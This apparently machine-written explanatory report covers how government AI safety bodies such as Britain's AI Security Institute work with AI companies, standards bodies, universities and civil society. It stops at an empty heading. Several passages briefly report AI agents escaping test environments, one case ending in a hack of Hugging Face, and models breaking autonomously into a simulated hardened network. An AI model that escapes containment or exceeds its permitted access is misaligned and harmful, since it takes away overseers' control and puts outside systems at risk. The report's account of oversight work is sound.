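# How government AI safety bodies work with standards organisations, civil society, universities and AI companies

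## What government AI safety bodies do and whom they depend on

A government AI safety body is a state-backed technical organisation that tests advanced AI models, researches their risks and advises government on them. Britain and the United States announced the first two in November 2023, and about a dozen governments now have or have promised one. Most of these bodies have no legal power over the companies whose models they test. They see an unreleased model only if its developer lets them, and the guidelines they publish are voluntary. Much of their work therefore involves dealing with the companies that build the models, the organisations that agree technical standards, universities, and civil society (charities, campaign groups and research groups).

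These models are general-purpose systems that can write text and computer code and do many other tasks. Companies that develop the most capable ones, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, are called frontier AI companies. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves. It might test whether the model can help someone break into a computer network, or whether users can word their requests to get around its safeguards.

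### Why governments created them

In 2023 most testing of the most advanced models took place inside the companies that built them. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, explains why the British government wanted its own tester. Michelle Donelan, the minister responsible, called the release of ChatGPT "a Sputnik moment for humanity", meaning that rapid progress had taken everyone by surprise. Developers had no common standard of quality for their tests, and outsiders, including governments, could not verify the results. Some tests also require very sensitive national security knowledge, which companies and academics do not have. Ministers also needed to understand the technology to write good rules for it. Rishi Sunak, the prime minister who created the institute, said companies "can't be left to mark their own homework"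 in an interview for The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

The UK institute grew out of a taskforce that the government set up in April 2023 with £100 million. It opened under its new name that November at an international summit at Bletchley Park. The United States announced its own institute at the same time, and Japan followed in February 2024. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024), a study for the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, calls these three the first wave. It shows that their resources were uneven at the start, with the US institute having $10 million and around a dozen staff. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, ten countries and the European Union agreed to link their bodies in an international network. In December 2025 it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement,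 Evaluation and Science.

### Names and locations

Both original bodies have dropped the word "safety" from their names. Britain's became the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The government told Parliament that the institute's staff would concentrate on risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The US body became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025 and the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in October 2026. *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026) reported that the federal government now uses "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", so the centre still tests the same kinds of commercial model.

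| Jurisdiction | Body | Where it sits | Since |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | AI Security Institute (AISI) | Cabinet Office | November 2023 |
| United States | CAISSI | National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in the Department of Commerce | November 2023 |
| Japan | AI Safety Institute | Information-technology Promotion Agency | February 2024 |
| European Union | AI Office | European Commission | 2024 |
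| Singapore | AI Safety Institute | Nanyang Technological University | May 2024 |
| South Korea | AI Safety Institute | Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute | November 2024 |
| Canada | AI Safety Institute | Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada | November 2024 |
| India | IndiaAI Safety Institute | Universities and other partners around a government hub | Announced January 2025 |
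| Australia | AI Safety Institute | Department of Industry, Science and Resources | Announced November 2025 |

France created a national institute for AI evaluation and security, INESIA, in January 2025. Kenya belongs to the network but has announced no details of its own body.

In July 2026, Britain's prime minister broke up the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, where the AI Security Institute was first based, and moved the institute to the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of government. According to the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*, responsibility for AI strategy and for the use of AI in the public sector moved with it. The institute now shares a department with officials whose job is to spread the use of AI. Its stated mission, on the UK government's *AI Security Institute* page, is still to give governments "a scientific understanding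 of the risks posed by advanced AI".

### How they differ from their neighbours

A regulator can order a firm to do something and punish it for refusing. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology said from the start that the UK institute would not have this role. The institute would not determine regulation, take responsibility for release decisions, or certify any system as "safe". It does not certify safety partly for a technical reason, which is that testers who find no dangerous ability may not have looked in the right way. Among these bodies, only the EU AI Office is also a regulator. It evaluates models as the others do, and it enforces the EU's AI Act against the companies that supply them.

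Standards organisations agree and publish technical standards through a formal consensus procedure. The best known are the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), and in Europe CEN and CENELEC. A government body can write a testing method much faster on its own authority, but the result is not an international standard. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is a government measurement agency that supports standards work but, despite its name, does not itself issue international standards.

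University laboratories study many of the same questions, usually without early access to models or secret information. They also recruit from the same small pool of researchers. *AI Safety Institutes* (Variengien and Martinet, 2024) points out that publicly funded bodies must compete for staff with very rich companies, which is one reason the UK institute opened an office in San Francisco.

A company's own safety team sees more than any of these. It can examine a model during training and ask colleagues to change it. But its members work for a firm with a product to sell, and the British government said it wanted evaluation "independent of commercial pressures".

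### Three functions and three criticisms

Araujo and colleagues sort the work of the first wave into research, standards and cooperation, with evaluations running through all of it.

Government AI safety bodies do research to develop better tests and safeguards. The UK institute, for example, has worked on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe in a particular setting. Engineers already write similar arguments for other hazardous technology. The institute also released Inspect, a free software framework for running evaluations, which other national institutes and private testers now use.

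Araujo and colleagues use "standards" to cover everything from draft guidelines to formal rule-making. In 2024 the US institute published draft guidance on managing the misuse of powerful models, while Japan's institute mapped its national guidelines for business onto NIST's framework for managing AI risk. Britain left official standard-setting to a separate hub led by the Alan Turing Institute, the national centre for data science and AI.

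International cooperation covers the summits, the international network, agreements between pairs of countries, and a scientific report on AI risk chaired by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, with a secretariat at the UK institute. In the United States, this work has since become partly competitive. NIST's page for its Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) lists among the centre's tasks assessing adversaries' systems and defending American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad.

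The same study describes three criticisms of these bodies. Some critics think they are too narrow because they focus on the safety of advanced models and leave out fairness and bias, or innovation and competitiveness. Others say they duplicate the work of existing institutions, especially standards organisations. Some also worry that they are too close to industry, which raises the risk of regulatory capture, where a public body comes to serve the industry it is meant to scrutinise.

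### What the partners bring and what they want

| Partner | What it has that the government body lacks | What it wants in return | Where the roles overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI companies | Unreleased models, and knowledge of how they work | Expert help in finding weaknesses; protection of trade secrets; few duplicate demands from different countries | Both run safety tests |
| Standards organisations | A recognised consensus procedure and international standing | Tested methods, expert time and money | Both write down how to test and manage AI |
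| Universities | Researchers, students, and time for long-term questions | Grants, computing power and access to models | Both do safety research, and in some countries the university hosts the government body |
| Civil society | Freedom to criticise, knowledge of harm to the public, and public legitimacy | Published results, a voice in decisions, and binding rules | Both examine companies' claims and advise lawmakers |

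The exchange with companies is the most direct. It is meant to teach government about the risks and help developers strengthen their systems, according to the AI Security Institute's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*. Companies provide voluntary access, which means they agree to give access to a model and may withdraw it. Voluntary access has become widespread. By May 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had all agreed to let the US centre test models before release, according to SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026), and the centre had completed more than 40 assessments.

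Money mostly goes from government AI safety bodies to universities. The AI Security Institute lists more than £15 million in research grants as part of its work. In 2024 NIST gave $6 million to Carnegie Mellon University for a joint centre on the testing and measurement of AI.

Civil society groups often want things that these bodies cannot provide. In September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and many other groups, including Consumer Reports and Public Citizen, wrote to US Senate leaders asking for mandatory safety standards and compulsory independent audits, which only a legislature can impose. A testing body without that power can give these groups information and listen to their views, but its agreements with companies may limit what it can share.

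Independent evaluators don't fit neatly into any of the four rows. They are non-governmental organisations or firms, separate from the developer, that test models or check safety claims. One example is Apollo Research, which is British. Some evaluators are charities and others sell their services, and customers may find it hard to tell a good one from a bad one. Other industries usually address this problem through accreditation, in which an authorised body formally recognises that an evaluator is competent and impartial.

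### One model from training to release

Suppose an American company is training a new model. Training takes weeks or months, and during that time only the company's staff can see the model, its training data and its weights (the numbers that training adjusts and which determine how the model behaves). The safety team can test early versions, and managers can halt the work. Government bodies know what the company chooses to tell them, and the public usually does not know the model exists.

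A company's employees may start using a model when training ends, well before any customer does. Outsiders can see little of this stage, though things can already go wrong. The signatories of the Senate letter complained that companies had not been fully open about cases in which unreleased models escaped control, and asked for independent examination before internal use as well as before release.

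The next step is pre-release testing, in which an outside body evaluates a model before the developer makes it available to customers. The company may invite the UK institute, the US centre and one or two independent evaluators. How much they learn depends on their access. Black-box access lets them send the model questions and tasks and study its answers, while white-box access also lets them examine its internal workings. They can see what the model is able to do more clearly if they may test a version from before the final round of training, which teaches it to refuse harmful requests. Variengien and Martinet warn that the access customers ordinarily have may not be enough for a thorough evaluation.

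If testers find that a model gives real help with a biological weapon, they can tell the company and warn ministers, but neither the UK institute nor the US centre can forbid the release. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) note in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that the UK institute cannot even compel a company to hand over a model, and that changing this would require new legislation. The company may well fix the fault, as companies often have, or it may choose to hold the model back. Anthropic held back Mythos in April 2026 because it thought the model's skill at finding security flaws made it too dangerous to release publicly. Anthropic decided who could use the model and who could test it. The Star reported that the UK institute was the only government organisation outside the United States to receive it for safety testing.

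Once a model is released, academics, journalists and campaigners can also test its behaviour, though they cannot look inside it unless the company publishes the weights. The US government's agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI provide for assessments after release as well as before, according to CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026). If the weights are public, government testers need no agreement. The US centre, for example, assessed GLM-5.2 after the Chinese company Z.ai had released it for anyone to download.

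The power to stop the model changes less. A company can switch off a model that runs on its own computers, but it cannot recall weights that others have copied. In Europe, the AI Office can demand information, run evaluations, fine the provider and have a model withdrawn from the market. Britain has no equivalent for general-purpose models. MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026) reports that the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research group, called in July 2026 for a regulator that could set conditions for release.

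### How a technical standard comes about and what makes it binding

A technical standard is a written agreement on how to do something, such as cut a screw thread or run a laboratory test. A standard for AI might specify how to measure whether a model helps a novice carry out a cyber-attack, so that two laboratories testing the same model can compare their results.

The work usually begins as research. Someone devises a method, other people repeat it, and a body such as the US centre writes it up as guidance. For example, NIST is taking public comments until 22 February 2027 on draft practices for evaluating "uplift", which is how much more a person can do with a model's help than without it. NIST will then revise the document and publish it as government guidance, which other countries and companies do not have to follow.

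To become an international standard, a method has to go through a standards organisation. Committees of experts from industry, government, universities and consumer groups debate successive drafts, and the organisation's members vote. ISO's members are national standards bodies, one for each country. The procedure is slow because it has to be open and settle objections. Araujo and colleagues think government safety bodies can mainly contribute speed and resources, by bringing expert staff and methods that already work.

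A finished standard becomes binding only when a law requires it or a customer writes it into a contract. Australia plans to use law. Its Office of AI, which opened in the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet in July 2026, is to design and legislate a national AI standard with mandatory requirements for large data centres, including requirements on their energy and water use.

The European Union uses voluntary standards and codes to help companies show that they comply with the law. A product that follows a harmonised standard, a type of European standard, is legally presumed to meet the corresponding EU requirement. A company may ignore the standard, but it must then prove compliance another way. For general-purpose models, the AI Act also provides for a voluntary code of practice that providers can follow to show compliance. A provider may lawfully refuse to sign the code, but it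 must still satisfy the AI Office, which usually takes more work.

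## The UK institute's voluntary testing agreements with AI companies

In June 2023, before the UK had an institute to test advanced AI models, Rishi Sunak said that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic would give the government "early or priority access" to their models for research and safety purposes. The Next Web's *UK's 'early access' to OpenAI and DeepMind models is a double-edged sword* (2023) reported that it was still unclear what the three companies had pledged to share. Later agreements have only partly clarified this.

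### From the Bletchley summit to 30 models

At the close of the Bletchley summit on 2 November 2023, Sunak announced what he called a "historic agreement". The Independent reported that under it the new institute would test leading firms' models before the public could use them. Sunak also said the companies at the summit had given Britain "privileged access" to their technology. The technology news site UKTN (2023) reported that it was unclear whether the agreement was voluntary or binding.

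The published text is much weaker than what Sunak promised. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the chair's statement from that day, records that political leaders and the heads of companies including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI "recognised the importance" of working together on tests of the next generation of models. They agreed that tests for dangerous abilities should take place before and after release. But no company committed to handing over a model, and the statement does not specify how much testers would see, how early they would see it, or what would happen if a company refused. It also gives each government a role in making sure that outsiders evaluate models developed in its country. Most of the companies present were American, so on a strict reading that role would fall to the US government for most of the models.

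By February 2024 the institute was already testing released models and had access to some unreleased ones, such as Google's Gemini Ultra, according to The Verge Today's *AI developers want the UK to move faster in testing AI models*, which summarised a Financial Times report. The Financial Times also reported that Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Meta were pressing the institute to say how long its tests would take and what would happen if it found a risk.

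That April, Politico reported that most of the leading developers had not let the institute test their models before release. It quoted Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, calling pre-deployment testing "a nice idea but very difficult to implement". In May the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* (2024) put the number at three of the four major developers and described the voluntary agreements as "fraying".

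The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee took up the matter the same month. According to Computer Weekly's *Next UK government must be prepared to legislate on AI, say MPs*, the committee wanted the government to publish a list of the models the institute had tested before release, with a summary of the findings, any changes developers had made as a result, and any they had declined to make. It also wanted the government to name companies that had refused access and give their reasons. Computer Weekly asked the responsible department whether it had tested all the models it expected to, but got no reply.

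The committee called a refusal of access a breach of the "reported agreement" at Bletchley, but the published statement contained no promise of access, so a company could withhold a model without breaking a written commitment. Confidentiality also made the dispute harder to settle, because the institute would have revealed its partners' product plans if it had named the unreleased models it had seen.

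The institute's access to models grew. Before it changed its name in February 2025, the AI Security Institute said it had published results on four large language models and carried out several pre-deployment tests. It had also begun testing jointly with its American counterpart. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer to Parliament on 28 April 2026, the minister Kanishka Narayan said the institute had tested over 30 models from companies including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

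Narayan did not say how many of those tests took place before release. He also did not list the models, the changes or any refusals, which the committee had asked for two years earlier. He was asked whether the government should require independent assessments before anyone develops AI with dangerous offensive capabilities. He replied by describing the institute's collaboration with companies and did not propose such a requirement.

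### What the agreements contain

Google DeepMind and the British government announced two memoranda of understanding on 11 December 2025. These are written statements of what two parties intend to do.

The broader agreement is the *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* (2025), signed by the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, and the company's chief executive, Demis Hassabis. Only one of its three main sections concerns security. In it, Google DeepMind agrees to give the institute "priority technical access" to its frontier models and to exchange information about signs of accelerating progress, economic effects and new security risks. The other sections cover public services and science. For example, the company will explore a "Gemini for Government" offer for departments and try to develop a version of Gemini grounded in England's national curriculum.

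The other agreement, with Google DeepMind, covers research. The company had let the institute test its most capable models since November 2023. *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute* (Isaac and Larter, 2025) describes their joint plans to study how to monitor a model's written reasoning, how a model might harm people's wellbeing while following instructions correctly, and how AI might affect the labour market.

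| Term | Government memorandum | Research memorandum, as Isaac and Larter describe it |
|---|---|---|
| Access | "Priority technical access" to frontier models | Proprietary models, data and ideas |
| Duration | 36 months | Not given |
| Legal force | Voluntary and not legally binding | Not given |
| Ownership of findings | No term | Not given |
| Publication | No term | Joint reports and publications |
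| Duty to fix what testers find | No term | Not given |

Even the clearest of these terms is loose. The government memorandum does not define "priority" or mention access before release. A company could satisfy the wording by giving the institute a model on launch day, ahead of other outside researchers. The agreement lasts 36 months, but testers may get very little time with any one model. The institute's tests of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, described below, ran over four days in November 2026, and OpenAI launched the model four days later.

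The depth of access also varies. In 2024 the Ada Lovelace Institute found that outside testers usually had only black-box access and could not examine the training data, which made it hard to judge whether a model might have abilities that nobody had tested for. By late 2026 OpenAI was giving the UK institute a version of its newest model with the cyber safeguards switched off, which ordinary customers could not get.

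Neither public document settles how a disagreement over ownership or publication would be resolved. For example, if the institute found a serious weakness a week before launch and the company disputed the finding, it is unclear from the documents whether the company could delay a public report, remove details from it or block it. A company could reasonably ask for time to repair a fault before anyone publishes it, and security researchers commonly agree to this. A right to stop publication altogether would go further, and the public terms neither grant it nor rule it out.

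The government memorandum creates no legal obligations, so it does not require the company to fix faults. Developers fix them because they want to, or because they would be embarrassed if the faults became public later.

### Flaws found and fixed

Developers seem to act on much of what the institute tells them. OpenAI said in September 2025 that the institute had sent it more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in the safeguards meant to stop ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 from helping with biological weapons, and that some of the reports had led to engineering fixes. Anthropic said the same month that government testers had found a general way around the safeguards on its Claude models, and that it had restructured its protections in response.

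Companies have little reason to invent faults in their own products, so these accounts are good evidence that the testers found real ones. They are weaker evidence of how well the system works overall, because each company chose what to disclose. The accounts don't show what share of the reported faults the developers fixed, or how long the fixes took. Narayan told Parliament that the institute's findings lead to "tangible changes" in models before deployment, but gave no examples. The committee was right to ask for a list of declined changes, because the government and the companies both gain from the impression that cooperation is going well.

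### The Zero Energy test

The institute's most detailed recent result is about computer hacking. The institute tests this ability by building cyber ranges, simulated computer networks that a model has to break into on its own. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a range called The Last Ones, a small, weakly defended company network whose designers left a route for an attacker to find.

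Its successor, Zero Energy, was meant to be much harder. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, describes a network with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. The network imitates the systems of a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the institute spent five months building the network with the security firm SpecterOps, and that the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's authority on computer security, reviewed the design.

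| Model (all from OpenAI) | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer." Staff were also struck that the two Astra models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which the institute had not seen in its ranges before.

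Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes several test conditions that made the task easier. OpenAI's cyber safeguards were off, so the results do not show what a member of the public could do with the product. Zero Energy had automated defences but no security team watching for intruders, and it was smaller than most company networks. A setup error also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than the designers intended. The models had no passwords, but they began roughly where an attacker would be after getting a first foothold. The experiment is therefore better evidence of the models' ability to move through a hardened network than of their ability to break into one from outside. The institute plans to test the two separately in the next version.

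The models also had no internet access, which may have held them back. The institute thinks their abilities probably go further than the test showed.

Zero Energy also served as an outside check on OpenAI's risk rating. The top level in the company's Preparedness Framework, its internal rules for dangerous capabilities, is "Critical". OpenAI says that a model reaches this level for cybersecurity if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. While Astra was still in preparation, OpenAI wrote that it could not rule out the Critical level, and by early September it said that the model had reached it, Kovacs (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s Astra Crosses ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold After Finding Zero-Days*. The institute said that its results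 supported the rating for both Astra models. Those results mainly concern the ability to attack a hardened target when given only a general goal.

*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a report by the outside security company Irregular, describes a more limited result. The abilities Irregular observed did not extend to successful attacks on fully hardened targets. The foothold in Zero Energy may explain part of the difference, and the two testers may also have meant different things by "hardened". Irregular's results also suggest why the missing security team matters, since GPT-6 Astra averaged 100% on network attack tasks but only 52% on evasion, almost the same as the older GPT-5.6 Sol.

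It is unclear what the institute's test changed at OpenAI. According to Thesis9, OpenAI said it launched GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter safeguards for riskier cyber help and extra vetting for customers who wanted broader access. But OpenAI had rated the earlier Astra model Critical two months before, so it might well have taken these steps anyway. The public learned of the institute's results two weeks after the launch.

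### The argument that companies could capture the institute

The institute could favour AI companies by choosing easier tests, softening its reports or delaying their publication, though it cannot relax enforcement as a captured regulator does, because it is not a regulator. The way its agreements work gives critics reason to worry about such favouritism.

Their argument starts from the institute's dependence on companies' goodwill. A company that dislikes how the institute treats one model can decline to provide the next. The danger is real, since the institute lost early access for a time in 2026. Its managers know this when they decide how hard to press a finding. The company does not have to threaten anyone, so there may be no email or meeting for a journalist to discover later.

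People also move between the AI Security Institute and AI companies. The institute advertises that its technical staff of more than 100 includes senior alumni of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Researchers who came from these companies may share their former colleagues' view of which risks matter, and those who hope to work there may not want to antagonise them.

The most public dispute about such moves concerns a different agency, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds cutting-edge research with public money. In September 2026 Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, wrote to Narayan about ARIA's chair, Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister. Clifford had accepted what she called a global lobbying role with Anthropic. In the committee's *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), Onwurah describes his plan to keep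 both posts as "a clear conflict of interest". She asked what assessment officials had made before agreeing to it, how they would stop commercially valuable information from passing to the company, and whether any conflict would be too serious to manage by having him step aside from particular decisions.

ARIA does not test models for the government, so the case is not evidence either way on whether the institute has softened a result, but it does show how small the group of people involved is. The same letter asked whether voluntary commitments were still enough after several OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test in July and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts models and datasets.

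Because much of the institute's work is secret, outsiders cannot check whether dependence and friendship have affected its judgement, and have to trust the people whose independence is in question.

The government's own interests add to the problem. Under its memorandum with Google DeepMind, the government arranges to test the company's models and explores using them across its departments. The memorandum states that taking part will neither help nor harm the company's bids for contracts. This addresses favouritism in procurement, but it would still be awkward to publish a damaging report about a model that civil servants and schools already use.

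### The case for closeness, and what would show capture

Supporters of the arrangement can reply that nobody can do this work without close contact with the companies. For Zero Energy, the institute wanted to know, a week before launch, what GPT-6.2 Astra could do with its cyber safeguards off, and only OpenAI could supply that version. There are also few people who know how to test such models well, and many of them learned how at the companies that build them. If the institute refused to hire them, it would be more independent but worse at finding faults.

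Sunak has defended the voluntary system, saying that companies such as OpenAI were "working really well" with the London testers and that the right thing was not to regulate (Olson, 2025, *ChatGPT Has Been Handed the Right to Self-Rule*). By then he was an adviser to Anthropic and Microsoft, so he is not a neutral source.

The reply is convincing about access and staff, but it does not justify all the secrecy. A company may need its plans kept quiet before a launch, but that is no reason to withhold, after the launch, when testers received the model, what kind of access they had, or whether the company reviewed the report. Testers can also work closely with a company without giving it the final say. The Ada Lovelace Institute points out that drug companies help regulators design clinical trials, but the regulators still decide whether a drug goes on sale.

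The Zero Energy report does not settle whether the institute is independent of the companies it tests. The institute published an alarming result about a partner's newest product, which a more timid body might have avoided. But the result agreed with a rating OpenAI had already announced, and a developer may not mind hearing that its model is extremely capable. Better evidence of independence would be if the institute contradicted a company's safety claims in a report, published it over the company's objections, and still received the company's next model.

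Capture would probably show up as a pattern across many tests. Someone with access to the records could check whether serious findings shrank between draft and publication after a company had read them, whether bad results came out later than good ones, and whether staff who had evaluated a company's models soon went to work for it. Comparing the institute's reports on different models would require less confidential material. The institute also tests models with public weights, such as GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, which it can get without an agreement. If its reports on these were consistently harsher than its reports on partners' models with similar faults, that would suggest that the need for access was affecting its work. The public evidence so far shows no such pattern, but there is little of it.

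### Testing a model and judging a product

Another objection, which would apply even to a completely independent institute, is that testing a model reveals little about the products people use. The Ada Lovelace Institute developed this argument in 2024 from interviews with dozens of people who work on evaluations, and later in a longer study, *Under the radar?* (2024).

Part of the problem is that the tests are fallible. A developer can train a model on the questions it will face, or choose tests on which the model does well. Existing methods also cover some risks much better than others, and are particularly poor at measuring effects on minority groups.

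Test results also depend on which version is tested. A small change to a product built on a model can alter its behaviour unpredictably and may undo safety features that the developer added. The Ada Lovelace Institute warned of a "bait-and-switch", in which the UK institute examines one version and billions of people use another. In Zero Energy the gap was deliberate, because the testers had asked to work without safeguards that OpenAI included in the released model. Defenders can therefore use the result to prepare for what could happen if someone gets around the safeguards, but customers cannot use it to judge how well the safeguards work.

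The most serious difficulty is that a model's safety depends on where it is used. An engineer testing an aircraft engine knows fairly well how an airline will use it, but a general-purpose model may end up in a search engine, a hospital or a classroom. The institute could establish that the model underlying the curriculum-based version of Gemini gives no useful help with weapons, but a teacher would still not know whether the classroom product explains fractions correctly or makes pupils too reliant on it. Finding out would require studying children as they use the finished product.

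How much this objection matters depends on the danger. For cyber-attacks or biological weapons, the main worry is what the model could help a determined person do, which testing the model can largely show. Testing reveals much less about harms that come from everyday use, such as bad advice or unfair treatment. The UK institute has shifted towards the first group of dangers since it added "security" to its name, though its research with Google DeepMind on wellbeing and the labour market is a partial exception.

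The Ada Lovelace Institute wanted the UK institute to work with sector regulators on how to test AI products where people use them, and suggested starting with tools the government was trying out on its own staff. It also called for new legal powers. In August 2025 it set out five tests for a promised AI bill to meet. One concerned who decides what "safe AI" means, according to MLex's *UK AI bill must address who defines AI safety, think tank says* (2025). Under the voluntary agreements, the UK institute and the companies largely decide this between themselves.

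## How the UK institute lost early access in 2026, and the case for legal powers

In September 2026 the US government asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give the UK institute new models to test until American agencies had tested them. Access was voluntary, so the companies could agree without breaking any British law. The US government dropped the request in October, but by then MPs were asking whether Britain should have the legal power to demand the models.

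### Mythos 5.1, the White House request and the reversal

By 9 September Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1 without letting the institute test it first. Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, reported that this was the first time the company had left the institute out. Anthropic announced that only a set of US organisations could use the model, and that it was working with the US government to give more partners access, in the US and abroad.

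On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share new models with the institute until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, reported that a British official confirmed the story to Bloomberg the next day. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, described this as the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model.

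A senior US official gave Politico two reasons. One was security, as the administration wanted to make sure American systems were safe before partners received the models. This worry is reasonable for a model that is good at finding software flaws, because defenders need time to fix them and each additional organisation that holds the model gives thieves another place to steal it from. This reason also implies that the delay would end once the American checks were complete.

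The official's other reason was "Because they're American companies", which would apply to harmless models as well as dangerous ones. The official said this had been the policy for every new frontier model. If that is true, the institute must have got its earlier access after American tests or with Washington's consent, and neither government had told the public so.

Politico reported that Anthropic seemed to have complied with the request, but neither Anthropic nor OpenAI would comment. Both companies had reason to take a request seriously. Stan notes that earlier in the year the US government had blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national.

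The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the administration had reversed its decision. American developers could again give the institute early access without getting into trouble with their own government, according to *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters account of the story in The Straits Times. The administration gave no public reason. Two days earlier, Donald Trump's new AI task force had said that developers must report security incidents involving their models, and Reuters saw signs of a softer attitude to safety rules in general.

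Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, the time between the two newspaper reports. It was longer for Anthropic's most capable model, Mythos 5.1, which the institute had been without since at least 9 September. The reversal let the companies share models if they wanted to, as they could before, but gave the institute no right to receive them. OpenAI was sharing again by November at the latest, when the institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra in the week before its launch.

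The institute's loss varied by model. Opus 5.5 and the two GPT-6 models were already on the market when the request became public, so testers could have studied them as customers, but without the special access that makes their work useful, such as a version with the cyber safeguards switched off. They could not use Mythos 5.1 even as customers. If that model had been able to break into software that British hospitals use, the British government would have had to learn this from Anthropic or the US government.

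### The pause in the institute's own testing

The institute had another problem in August 2026, when AI agents it was testing acted outside the test environment. Agents are AI systems that use software tools to carry out tasks by themselves. The institute tests them inside closed computer systems so that an agent attempting an attack can do no harm elsewhere. It described the incident in a post, paused its riskiest tests and resumed most of the work in October.

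The pause overlapped with the weeks when the institute lacked the newest American models, so it is hard to say how much the White House request hindered its work. Even with access to Mythos 5.1, the institute might not have run its most dangerous tests on it in September.

The incident also complicates the argument for giving the institute more models. Its testers ask for versions without safeguards, which can do the most damage if they get out. A law entitling the institute to such models would have to specify how securely it must hold them.

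To its credit, the institute stopped the tests and told the public, as MPs wanted companies to do. Chi Onwurah's September letter for the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee also asked whether developers' reporting requirements for incidents like the Hugging Face hack were adequate. But government testers and private evaluators run the same agents, sometimes with fewer safeguards, so a reporting law that covered only developers would miss some accidents.

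### Who holds the institute to account

In July 2026 another Commons committee, which oversees the business department, asked to meet the institute. The committee was finishing an inquiry into AI and the future of work. Nobody confirmed the meeting for almost two months, and the institute then proposed a date during the party conference recess, when MPs would be away. On 7 September the committee's chair, Liam Byrne, wrote to Henry de Zoete, who runs the institute, to complain that this was "not the way we expect public institutions to work together with Parliament" (Byrne 2026, *Business and Trade Committee meeting*). He asked for a reply within eight days and sent a copy to Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI.

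There may be an innocent explanation. The committee made its request in the month that the institute moved to the Cabinet Office, and the testing incident followed in August. Byrne mentioned neither event. Still, if the institute has time to brief companies on its findings, it should also make time for MPs.

The institute eventually gave evidence on 13 October, alongside senior officials, in a session described in the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). Former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic spoke first about the safety concerns that had led them to leave. Representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind then answered questions about that evidence and how they work with the institute.

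Formally, the institute's directors answer to ministers, and ministers answer to Parliament. The move to the Cabinet Office has complicated this, because the committee that complained examines the business department, to which the institute does not belong. The committee can still question Narayan, who holds posts in both departments, and Onwurah's committee writes to him about the same subjects. Committees can summon witnesses and publish their evidence, but they cannot order the institute to publish a test result or to press a company harder.

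MPs also lack the information they need to judge the institute's work. In 2024 they asked for a list of tested models, declined changes and refused requests. They still have not received it, so hearings depend on what witnesses choose to mention. Ministers can see more, but those responsible for the institute also want AI companies to invest in Britain.

This would matter more if the institute had legal powers. A body that can only ask for a model can do limited harm to a company. If the institute could demand one, Parliament would need to decide when it may do so, who may see the model, and where a company could appeal.

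### What the business committee recommended

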